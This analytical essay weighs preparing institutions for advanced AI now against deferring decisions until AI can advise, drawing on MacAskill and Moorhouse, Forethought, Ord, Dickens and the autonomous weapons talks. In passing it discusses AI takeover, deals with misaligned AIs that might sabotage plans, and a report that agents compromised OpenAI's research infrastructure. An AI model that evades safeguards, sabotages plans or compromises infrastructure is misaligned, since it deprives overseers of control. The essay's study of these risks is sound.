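# Preparing institutions for advanced AI now, or leaving decisions until AI can advise

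## Why leave decisions until AI can advise?

Artificial intelligence may speed up science and technology so much that societies face many consequential decisions within a few years, some of them hard to reverse. Governments, companies and citizens could prepare for those decisions now. They could also deliberately leave a question open until AI can help answer it. This is deferral, which some authors call "punting". People who expect AI to give much better advice soon have a reason to wait for it. The risk is that the advice comes later than expected, or that the chance to act has passed by the time it comes.

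Here, AI advice means analysis, forecasts or proposals that AI produces and people remain free to reject. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Aligned AI reliably pursues the goals its developers or users intend.

### A century of progress in a decade

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does most research and technological progress becomes many times faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. In that timeline, people walk on the moon in mid-1929, and the atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His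 brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a far riskier course.

If everything sped up tenfold, history would run faster but end in the same place. Problems arise when some things do not speed up. People still need time to read, argue and change their minds, and institutions still follow fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version of the thought experiment, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

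Their case that this could happen starts with the amount of research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. On the trends they cite, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let a population of AI researchers of fixed quality grow 25-fold a year. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI's contribution is small, but once AI matches the total human contribution, it would soon far exceed it.

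To turn effort into progress they use a standard equation from growth economics:

g = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of technology, S is research effort, A is the current level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, and β at 2.4, because each discovery makes the next one harder to find. For g to stay constant, S^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, which makes g equal to λ/β times the growth rate of effort. With effort growing 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year. For technology to improve ten times faster for a decade, effort must first jump about 21.5-fold and then grow 40% a year, an increase of roughly 620-fold in all. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches human researchers, and AI does not set off a self-sustaining cycle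 of improvements to its own software. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. According to the equation, that produces more than three hundred years of progress.

The obvious weakness of this argument is that research also needs laboratories, pilot plants and patients in drug trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required effort another tenfold, which the conservative scenario still easily exceeds. But they also report a less favourable model, which they credit to Phil Trammell, in which researchers gradually run out of tasks they can do in parallel and extra effort adds less and less. In that model, the same ten-million-fold increase makes technology grow about thirteen times faster than now, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find, and they concede that the case is no longer clear. They still judge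 a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. How much one trusts that judgement depends mostly on how far one thinks more reasoning can replace slow experiments, and even they expect mathematics and computer science to advance much faster than drug development.

By December 2026, AI's abilities were already uneven. AI had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. But they are less capable at research as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that benchmark tasks are self-contained and give quick feedback, whereas working researchers have to choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment to finish. AI is also stronger on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended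 ones, and most policy questions are open-ended. Methods for aligning and monitoring the models are still imperfect.

### What societies would have to decide

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a grand challenge if it forces society to make a consequential, hard-to-reverse decision during an intelligence explosion. Formally, decisions about it must shift the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference in value between painless human extinction and a civilisation whose members all cooperate for the best outcome. They list AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, concentration of power, the lock-in of particular values, AI agents and digital minds (AI systems or simulated beings that may have morally important experiences or interests), space governance, new competitive pressures and disruption to collective reasoning. They also include sharing out abundance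 and unknown unknowns.

Several of these would arrive close together. In *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"* (2025), an interview with Rob Wiblin, MacAskill compares decision-makers to a medieval king who must move from bows to atomic weapons while learning that he descends from apes and that his god does not exist.

### The argument for deferral

Faced with such a list, a sceptic can reply that nearly all of it can wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse state the reply in order to answer it, and it runs roughly as follows:

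1. Most grand challenges will arise only after superintelligence exists.
2. If that superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over, and preparation for the other challenges will have made no difference.
3. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve the other challenges, and will do so better than anyone could today.
4. Therefore the only challenge that needs work now is alignment.

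Drug discovery is the best example in favour of waiting. Suppose AI will soon make the search for new drugs dramatically faster. If a laboratory spends more today on searching without AI, the extra work would help patients only until AI arrives. AI would then find far more drugs than the laboratory had, so the money would do more good elsewhere.

The example works because searching for candidates is nearly pure cognitive work, and a molecule nobody looks for this year will still be there to find in three years. But Watney (2026), in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, an essay announcing a policy team at the funder Coefficient Giving, points out that AI could fill the pipeline with plausible drugs while slow, expensive clinical trials still limit how many reach patients. A health ministry persuaded by the example should stop paying for the manual search. Putting off trial reform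 as well would be a mistake, because that reform takes years and becomes more valuable when candidates are plentiful.

*Which questions can't we punt?* (2026), from Forethought, the research group where MacAskill works, makes a more careful case for deferral in AI strategy research, where there are more open questions than people to study them. At some point AI will multiply the capacity for such research many times over, so an extra month of human work today may be worth orders of magnitude less than it seems, unless the result is needed before then or helps bring the AI assistance forward. Researchers should therefore concentrate on the decisions people will face in the next few years, and postpone questions about later stages unless there is a reason to take them up early.

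Applied consistently, this reasoning would postpone more than the sceptic's does. Much of the work on aligning superintelligence itself would wait, as would the governance of space and legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents. Work on the safety of the weaker systems that will do the later research would continue now. But the essay leaves more room than the sceptic's argument for present work on matters other than alignment, such as whether constitutional checks and balances will still function once AI does much of the work of government.

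### Where the argument can fail

The premise about timing is the easiest to doubt. A group inside a government or an AI company might use AI well short of superintelligence to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before that of AI seizing power for itself, since it is easier for AI to help willing people who already hold some power. If such a group succeeded, it would also control the superintelligence that everyone else had hoped would help them. Something similar could happen to public debate if AI became good at persuasion before anyone could use it to govern persuasive AI.

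Other problems arise late but need early work. A new treaty or institution can take years to negotiate, and better analysis does not necessarily shorten the bargaining. The officials who will make the final decisions need background knowledge they may not have time to gain once events speed up. For some problems, the chance to act passes before the problem arises.

Good advice from AI may not lead to good decisions. Aligned superintelligence might be available only to the heads of a few companies. Rules on procurement and data privacy might keep it out of government offices, and leaders who now pick advisers for their loyalty may treat AI advice the same way. MacAskill's deeper worry, in the interview with Wiblin, is that people will know what is right and not care. He says information about the suffering of farmed animals is easy to find, but people choose not to look for it. If he is right,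 more intelligence will change little on some moral questions, and much depends on who has influence when the law first takes shape. Watney similarly argues that some political disputes over AI are conflicts of values, which people have to negotiate through democratic processes whatever the evidence shows.

The division between aligned and misaligned superintelligence is also too simple. A reader replying to the forum announcement of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* objected that nobody has shown superintelligence can be aligned. The reader meant this as a criticism of the paper, but it is a stronger objection to deferral, which has no fallback if an aligned adviser never arrives. MacAskill argues in the interview that even an AI takeover could end in many ways, from human extinction to a world in which people live well but no longer control the future. The values developers give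 their systems could affect which of these happens, so some preparation might matter even if alignment fails.

These objections hardly weaken the case for deferring the drug search, but they are close to decisive against waiting for superintelligence to undo a coup. Deferring every decision therefore cannot be right, though it doesn't follow that every grand challenge on the list needs an answer this decade.

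### Settling, preparing or leaving

For any one question there are three responses.

People can settle the matter now by adopting a rule or signing an agreement that they mean to keep. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest starting with the principle that no individual or small group should be able to take complete control of the US government. Almost everyone in the United States would probably agree to this today, but the agreement may not survive once it becomes clear who stands to gain. Settling now gives up option value, the extra worth of keeping a choice open because one may learn something first. That loss can be large in a field where views change quickly. Watney recalls that two or three years ago AI safety researchers generally wanted to include alignment research in training data, so that models would learn what people wanted of them. The emerging view is that this research should be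 left out, because it can also teach a model to evade the safeguards it describes. A law requiring developers to include it would now be doing harm.

People can instead build the capacity to decide well while leaving the decision itself open. Watney wants proposals tested and their legislative language worked out in advance, because large policy changes tend to come in unpredictable bursts. For example, the United States created NASA, the research agency DARPA and a national programme of education funding within a year of the Soviet Union launching Sputnik. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing in advance on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI having automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Such an agreement need not commit anyone to a particular policy, but it would spare governments an argument about whether the emergency had started.

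People can also leave the question alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse would mostly do this with nanotechnology and technology for reshaping human preferences, both of which they expect late in the intelligence explosion, though they would still like a few people to become expert in them. *Which questions can't we punt?* similarly recommends giving quick first-pass answers even to questions that look safe to postpone, in case they aren't.

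The responses can also be combined. For example, a temporary agreement now to send no settlement probes beyond the Solar System would let the much larger question of who may settle other stars wait for better advice.

### Von Neumann's version of the problem

The mathematician John von Neumann, then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, faced much the same choice seventy years earlier about nuclear weapons and the prospect of climate control. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay for *Fortune*, von Neumann (1955) began by observing that human reaction times and habits fix most time scales. People had therefore mostly used faster technology to do larger things in the same time, over more of the earth's surface, rather than the same things in less time. By 1955 the world was running out of surface, so faster technology could not keep expanding in this way.

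He thought a ban on dangerous technologies would fail because useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate, and because only a world authority could enforce the ban. Such an authority could exist only if nations had already resolved their conflicts. He thought abolishing war was a better answer but doubted that the will to do it would last, since the revulsion at war that followed the First World War had faded within twenty years. He concluded that the only remaining option was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

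Of the three responses, von Neumann's comes nearest to preparing without settling. He called for new political forms and procedures, and although he was sure that computers would help with economic and other planning, he did not propose to wait for them. He asked for human qualities, "patience, flexibility, intelligence". He can still look like an early advocate of deferral, because he held that nobody can predict how technology will transform politics, that it would be unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance, and that most first guesses are wrong, as some of his own were. He thought that within a few decades energy might be free and large-scale intervention in the climate would probably come about.

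Watney thinks the decades after the essay proved von Neumann right. Governments worked out the International Atomic Energy Agency, the test-ban treaties, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the hotline between Washington and Moscow piece by piece, with errors in both directions. They took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban nuclear testing in the atmosphere. If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, the weapons developed in those eighteen years would appear in less than two, but diplomats would still need the usual time to negotiate.

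## Judging whether AI advice will arrive in time

Whether a decision can wait for AI advice depends first on timing. Three estimates give a rough answer: the date the decision is due (D), the lead time between starting a preparation and being able to use it (L), and the date when useful AI advice becomes available to the decision-makers (A). The preparation must start by D − L. If A comes before that date, they can wait for the advice. If A comes later, they have to start without it, even if the advice will arrive long before the decision is due.

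Suppose governments will need a treaty by the end of 2034, and negotiating and ratifying it will take six years. They have to start by the end of 2028. If an AI adviser becomes good at treaty design at the end of 2030, the talks should already have begun two years earlier, even though the deadline is still four years away. If governments need only a report in 2034, and the same adviser could write it in a week, they can leave the whole job to it.

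Faster AI progress also brings forward both the better advisers and the decisions. If AI advances twice as fast from the end of 2026 as these governments expected, the adviser arrives at the end of 2028 and the decision falls due at the end of 2030. The report can still wait for the adviser, but the treaty talks, which still take six years, should have started in 2024. So anyone who expects very rapid progress has more reason than others to begin slow preparations now, though they can still put off pure analysis.

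### The just-in-time view

In *Which questions can't we punt?*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Rose Hadshar and a co-author apply a similar test to research on AI strategy. They put the decisions of the next few years first, an approach they call "just-in-time".

They focus on an "early period", which ends a month or two after the world's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's, to give the new capacity time to produce results. They guess that this point is five years away, with a range of perhaps 1.5 to 15 years, but describe the figure as eyeballed. Unless AI improves extremely suddenly, the early period will end before superintelligence arrives. The approach also relies on AI progress being continuous enough that small transformations tend to come before the corresponding large ones, so that people face the hardest decisions with better help than they have now.

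Researchers need a reason to study a question about a later stage now rather than later, beyond a general argument that the field is important and neglected. For example, some proposals involve making deals with AI systems that might otherwise sabotage human plans. It may be worth asking now whether AIs able to keep a bargain will exist by the time people want to make one, but working out exactly which preferences would lead a misaligned AI to accept can wait. The essay also does not recommend planning backwards from the distant future. It covers the period until the world economy has grown roughly a hundredfold, and expresses doubt that anyone can reason reliably about what follows.

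The essay makes an exception for basic concepts. AI may learn to do research within an existing set of ideas before it can devise better ones. If so, clearer concepts from people would stay useful for longer and would also improve the AI's work. Some of this thinking may also take many years because the steps have to be done in sequence. The essay's example is how beings of vastly different mental capacity and size could live together on healthy terms.

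However, a single threshold for research capacity doesn't show which kinds of research AI can do well. Total capacity could grow a hundredfold because AI had become very good at forecasting chip production, while it remained poor at constitutional design. According to the essay, nobody knows the order in which abilities will arrive. If strategic research comes late, a great deal could happen before the early period ends.

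### What a chance of help is worth

The philosopher Toby Ord replied that the essay's argument works if we are certain which topics will receive more than a hundred times as much work before people need the results. But he was far from certain, and he thought this substantially weakened the conclusion.

Suppose that with probability p a topic does receive this flood of later work, so that work on it today is worth only a hundredth of what it would otherwise be. With probability 1 − p the flood never comes and today's work keeps its full value. On average, today's work then keeps this fraction of its value:

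(1 − p) + p/100

| Chance of abundant later work (p) | Value that present work keeps | How much better a late topic must otherwise be to match an early one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.5% | about 2 times |
| 0.9 | 10.9% | about 9 times |
| 0.99 | 1.99% | about 50 times |

At p = 0.5, nearly all the remaining value of present work comes from the cases in which AI help never arrives, so it hardly matters whether later AI would make that work a hundred or a thousand times less valuable. Ord pointed out that one person's best project in one field is quite often more than twice as good as their best in another. A specialist who would do three times as much good on a late topic should therefore stay with it at p = 0.5, but should probably move at p = 0.9. Ord concluded that timing is an important factor in choosing what to work on, but that it cannot rule out a topic by itself.

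He then worked out how a whole field should divide its effort. He assumed logarithmic returns, so each doubling of the total work on a topic adds the same value. If people have done x units of work on a topic of importance w, one more unit is worth w/x. The chance of later help reduces this to (1 − p) × w/x, ignoring the small p/100 term. A field gets the most from its effort when one more unit is worth the same on every topic, so x should be proportional to (1 − p) × w.

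A late topic should then receive half as much total work at p = 0.5, and a tenth as much at p = 0.9, as an equally important topic that AI will not reach in time. Twelve researchers choosing between two such topics would split eight to four at p = 0.5 and about eleven to one at p = 0.9. At p = 0.99, the late topic would get less than a quarter of one person's time. A late topic that is ten times as important should get an equal share at p = 0.9. Since x includes past work, a late topic that almost nobody has studied may need new people even if its proper share is small. All of this is much more work than the quick first-pass answers that the essay recommends for postponed questions.

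Ord acknowledged that he had assumed help would be either overwhelming or negligible. If the bad half of the cases at p = 0.5 still brought enough help to halve the value of present work, the 50.5% would fall to 25.5%. The result therefore depends heavily on how much help arrives in the bad cases.

### Whether anyone can be more than 90% sure

Cotton-Barratt agreed with the mathematics but doubted that a discount was the right way to think about the choice. If present work on a late topic matters mainly where AI help fails to arrive, researchers should design it for those cases. For example, a study of treaty verification would assume that the negotiators have no AI analysts. Researchers should also ask how much influence they have in such cases. Cotton-Barratt expected a world without timely help to go significantly worse, but a worse world is not necessarily easier to improve, and he was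 unsure whether people had more influence over that world or over one where help arrives in time. People might also be able to make sure that the help arrives.

Ord accepted both points. He replied that someone already working on a late topic can easily imagine that no advanced AI will assist, though this is harder when choosing between topics. He added that the value of making AI help more likely is, if anything, easier to see for someone who treats that help as uncertain.

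They disagreed about how high p can go. Ord had written that he found it hard to get above 90%. Cotton-Barratt expected a technological singularity to bring enormous progress in many directions, but he also expected some of the things people eventually want to do to be far harder than others. He did not assume that people would do useful things as soon as they became feasible, but he thought that once something useful has become very easy, the chance that somebody will do it can be above 90%. He suggested that people living before the industrial revolution might reasonably have predicted that capacity for thinking about space strategy would grow a lot before anyone went to the moon.

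He also thought AI tools for understanding strategy would probably be in use before the most radical changes, because they were an obvious thing to build and many people would want them. Forethought's *Design sketches* proposes such tools but warns that language models are currently inconsistent at judging how confident to be, which matters most on questions where past frequencies give little guidance.

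Ord remained doubtful for three reasons. People outside the AI companies may not have access to the best tools. The analysis may be needed earlier than expected, for instance because new ideas take time to win acceptance. And AI's abilities are uneven, so its engineering could improve rapidly well before its conceptual and philosophical work does.

It is well established that AI's abilities are uneven. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that match experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. In Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter in November 2026, James Tillman gives a reason to expect strategy to lag behind other skills. Some recent models keep improving when they spend far more computation on a task than they spent on any single task in training. Tillman expects this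 to go furthest in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where small steps forward are easy to recognise. Someone designing a constitution can rarely tell so easily whether they are making progress. But he expects the gains to spread as AI gets better at noticing small differences in quality, so the lag need not be long.

I find Ord's position the more convincing on any particular decision.

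The moon comparison supports a large growth in capacity, while Ord's doubts are about who will have that capacity and when. AI work will make present work redundant only if the tools are good enough at the relevant questions, the right people have them, and the results come early enough to act on. If each condition has a 95% chance and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is only 86%. Cotton-Barratt's confidence is more plausible for questions that arise very late, when all three are likely to hold. He asked only for a chunk of the field's effort to follow the just-in-time approach, which Ord's arithmetic would also support.

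### Reasons to start early

Ord had considered the timing of such work long before AI could do much of it. In 2014 Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, set one reason for delay against four for starting early. (Existential risks threaten human extinction or a comparably permanent loss.)

The reason to delay is that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see its form, its likelihood or the best way to tackle it. Someone might spend a decade on the safety of self-improving AI and then learn that another risk mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He reasoned partly that later researchers would have better tools, and AI advice is an extreme example of a better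 tool.

Other kinds of work lose value if they wait:

- Course setting means finding out that a field is heading the wrong way and changing direction. The earlier it happens, the less effort goes to waste.
- Self-improvement covers training, better organisation and anything else that raises a person's or group's abilities for good.
- Growth means using labour now to obtain more labour later. Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting people might yield a hundred hours of later work, although a movement that grows too fast can lose its values or collapse.
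- Serial depth matters where each stage has to finish before the next begins, as with the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord was least certain about this one, because examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

In 2014, Ord advised favouring course setting, self-improvement and growth for about a decade, then doing more of the direct research. He relied on a survey of experts whose median estimate gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers. That decade has passed. If the early period has about five years left, growth has little time to compound. Money invested at a real return of 3% buys only 16% more labour after five years. The dangers are also closer and easier to see, and two years of serial work is a large part of the time remaining. Leaving aside the prospect of AI help, Ord's factors now favour direct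 work much more than they did in 2014.

### Work that extra thinking does not speed up

Strategy research is unusually easy to postpone because it consists almost entirely of thinking, whereas most preparation also includes steps that have to wait for people or materials. Suppose a treaty needs one year of analysis and five years of negotiation. If AI makes the analysis a hundred times faster, the total falls from six years to five years and four days. Similarly, a system for detecting new pathogens still requires someone to manufacture the equipment, install it and train people to respond to its warnings.

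AI could also shorten some of these steps, for example by drafting compromises overnight or finding a faster way to make a sensor. But it may do little to change a legislature's calendar or reduce one government's distrust of another.

It often helps to separate the slow part of a job from the thinking. Governments can begin regular talks and train negotiators before anyone knows the best wording for a treaty. This is fairly safe because, as Ord's 2014 essay argues, political influence, money and committed supporters are useful for many purposes, so they keep most of their value if the original view of the problem turns out to be wrong. Buying specialised equipment early is riskier, since better analysis may lead to a different design.

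### The pace of automated research

AI companies' reports on their own research give some evidence about when useful AI advice might exist. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

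Before June 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. If the ratio kept tripling about every two and a half months, it would pass 100 in the spring of 2027, much earlier than the just-in-time essay's central guess for strategic research.

That conclusion would be wrong, because running time is a poor measure of useful work. An agent that spends all night on a failed experiment still adds to the total. Agents also needed at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People at OpenAI still do the work that most resembles strategy, which includes setting research priorities, judging which results to pursue and deciding whether to scale up or pause a system. High-level planning remained a minimal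 part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and, along with computing power, to become the main limits on progress.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published on 18 November, measured how often agents finish tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share completed unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. If the rate for the shorter tasks climbed steadily, it passed 35% in July, only about three months before the rate for the longer tasks reached that level.

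Success rates varied widely around these averages. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Both results come from software, where a program either runs or fails. These figures make it reasonable to expect AI to do much of the technical research at leading companies within a few years, but they are much weaker evidence about when AI could advise on treaties or constitutions.

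OpenAI's internal use of AI also bears on Ord's point about access. In August a tenth of its researchers were each using more than $7,000 of AI a day at list prices, which comes to at least $1.75 million each over 250 working days. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day. Few ministries would pay that for one analyst. Prices for a given ability fall quickly, but a ministry that waits for lower prices gets its advice later.

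### Whether a pause would buy enough time

The writer Michael Dickens doubts that research, whether it starts now or later, can solve in time the problems that would remain after AI was aligned. These include AI welfare, conflict between AIs, permanent mass unemployment and the possibility that humanity is badly wrong about ethics. He argues that ordinary research will not be enough if transformative AI arrives within a decade, because people have made little progress on comparable philosophical problems in 300 years and failure on any one problem could be catastrophic. He also does not expect AI to solve these problems by default, because he thinks it will be worse at philosophy than at AI research, so the intelligence explosion will come before it is good enough at philosophy to help. On balance he favours pausing frontier AI development, though he doubts that a pause is achievable or would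 help.

He is right that having many problems makes success less likely. If each of the eight he lists had an independent 80% chance of being solved, the chance of solving them all would be only 17%. But several of them may not need a solution in his sense. Governments can respond to mass unemployment by adopting a way to distribute income, which doesn't require a breakthrough in philosophy. They can also make it harder for malevolent people to gain power without first having a complete theory of how a good society would use that power.

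The slow progress of philosophy is also a reason not to pause. If 300 years brought little progress, another ten years of human research would probably bring little more. Dickens acknowledges that most people care little about some of these problems, and that an aligned superintelligence might handle them better than people would, even if nobody had directed it to. But he also notes that AI companies mostly ignore the problems, so the present course is unlikely to solve them.

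The timing of a pause makes a large difference. A pause that began today would delay the decisions and the AI advisers by about the same amount, so the interval between them would not change much. A pause that began after capable advisers existed, but before superintelligence, would lengthen that interval. Dickens also discusses this later pause, and one critic of his essay added that it should also reduce the risk from misaligned AI, since people would have much stronger evidence of their ability to control human-level systems than superintelligent ones.

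Slow preparations would benefit from either kind of pause. In the faster version of the treaty example, six years of talks beginning at the end of 2026 would finish two years after the deadline. A four-year pause would move the deadline to the end of 2034, two years after the talks finished. This seems a better argument for a pause than the one from philosophy, because treaty talks are more likely than philosophical debates to finish in a predictable time.

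Short, partial pauses have already happened. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. On 7 August it restricted work on its Astra model because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the drop. A pause limited to the strongest models could therefore shift most of their computing power to other work, including research that makes the next models stronger.

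Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. But a pause that binds competing companies and countries would take a long time to arrange. People who want to be able to stop once AI reaches human level would have to start preparing now, as Dickens recommends, without waiting for AI to tell them how.

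## Finding opportunities that close early

Sometimes the opportunity to deal with a problem disappears before the problem arrives. When this happens, even quick work may have to begin before AI can help with it.

Comparing dates can show whether a decision can wait for AI advice, as long as the deadline is the date when the opportunity closes, not the date when the problem arrives. Suppose two rival countries will need an agreement on sharing power by the end of 2035, the talks will take two years, and an AI adviser will become useful at the end of 2030. If both countries will still be willing to sign in 2035, the talks can start at the end of 2033, three years after the adviser becomes useful. But if one country will be so far ahead by the end of 2030 that it has no reason to sign, the talks have to start by the end of 2028, two years before the adviser becomes useful.

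*Which questions can't we punt?* favors postponing decisions but accepts that early choices may set precedents or be hard to reverse, and that coalitions take time to build. The disagreement is therefore about how often these reasons to act early apply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes several kinds of opportunities that close early, some much better supported than others.

### Precedents

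The first rule on a subject tends to last because people come to rely on it. Companies design products to comply with it, courts use it to decide new cases, and anyone who wants to change it has to win over people who are used to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the internet, which still depends on early protocols such as TCP/IP and on Section 230, the American law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. AI agents have few such rules yet. Someone will have to decide who is liable when an agent causes harm, how to trace an action back to the agent's user, and whether a country must hand over a rogue agent that has crossed its border. Rules written for today's agents could still be in force when agents are far more capable, just as the Outer Space Treaty has lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged.

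A bad first rule can last for the same reasons as a good one, so the fact that precedents last is not always a reason to hurry. Governments also abandon some precedents when following them becomes a disadvantage. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, because they feared an attack by Russia. Governments could abandon a rule on AI weapons in the same way, particularly if they accepted it only because they did not yet want the weapons.

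### The autonomous weapons talks

Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, are the main current test of whether governments can set a precedent in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that norms and laws adopted now could affect how far countries later build up drone armies.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement, by consensus and without deciding the agreement's legal status. The Netherlands, which chairs the group, has been revising a draft, known as the "rolling text", with the other members since 2024. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than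 70 countries held this view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

In November the countries met in Geneva to decide whether to begin those talks. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four others proposed that they should. The most detailed account is Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a newsletter article published by the campaign group Lex International. A clear majority initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in dispute, and delegates were considering replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate".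 On Friday a draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Overnight the treaty's supporters dropped the requirement that the result be binding. At about two on Saturday morning the text still included a promise to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both points, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

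Løvold takes a side in this dispute, but an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), reports the same outcome. The countries will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but have not committed to binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a significant achievement, though she conceded that others might see the glass as half empty.

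Better analysis would probably not have changed this outcome. The delegates had a definition, a draft and a majority, but the convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given him no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. An AI adviser might have found a cleverer compromise, but it could not have made the Russian government want a compromise.

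The opportunity has not yet closed. Activists say that drones able to strike targets independently are already in use in a few conflicts, but no army has deployed them widely. Governments would now be giving up only weapons they might want, but that will change once their armies have trained with them and come to depend on them. On the present schedule, there will be no accord to sign for at least two more years.

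Agreeing sooner on weak terms could also do harm. Under one version of the November text, the new instrument would mainly have clarified or codified existing law, adding new rules only "where necessary". If that version had passed, governments that oppose new rules could have cited it for decades as proof that existing rules were enough.

Løvold concludes that countries that want binding rules will have to seek them outside the convention. They would have wide support. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, that many states have backed a resolution on the subject in the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Supporters of the landmine ban did this in the 1990s, when talks under the same convention produced only partial restrictions. The United States and Russia never joined the resulting treaty and would probably stay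 out of one on autonomous weapons too, which would leave two of the leading developers free to continue.

### Lead times and terms of office

Delegates had been discussing autonomous weapons for well over a decade by November. The six years allowed for a treaty in the earlier examples may therefore be too short when a major power is unwilling. If governments open talks only once a danger is obvious, they may still be arguing about whether to negotiate a treaty when the danger arrives.

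Lead times also affect who will be in charge when AI becomes decisive. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this particularly important, because some leaders would use superintelligence to benefit people widely, and others would use it to serve themselves or a harmful ideology. Terms of office usually last years, chief executives often stay about as long, and finding a replacement can take months or years. If AI becomes decisive in 2031, the American president will be the winner of the November 2028 election or a mid-term successor. The parties will choose most of their candidates for that election in the first half of 2028, so voters who care how a candidate would use such power have less than two years to find out.

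This is hard to act on because people disagree about who is responsible enough to hold power, and a campaign to put the right people in charge of superintelligence could itself look like an attempt to seize power. It may be easier to agree on rules for removing a leader, such as giving a company board with outside members the power to dismiss the chief executive. Elections also recur, so the choice made in 2028 would be permanent only if the winner, or someone the winner failed to stop, used AI to keep the next election from mattering.

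### The bargaining power of AI researchers

AI companies still need their researchers, so the researchers have some say over what the companies do. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board had left. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it.

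Automation weakens the threat of a staff walkout. If people do 80% of a company's research and half of them walk out, the company loses 40% of its research output. Once people do only 10% of the research, the same walkout reduces output by 5%.

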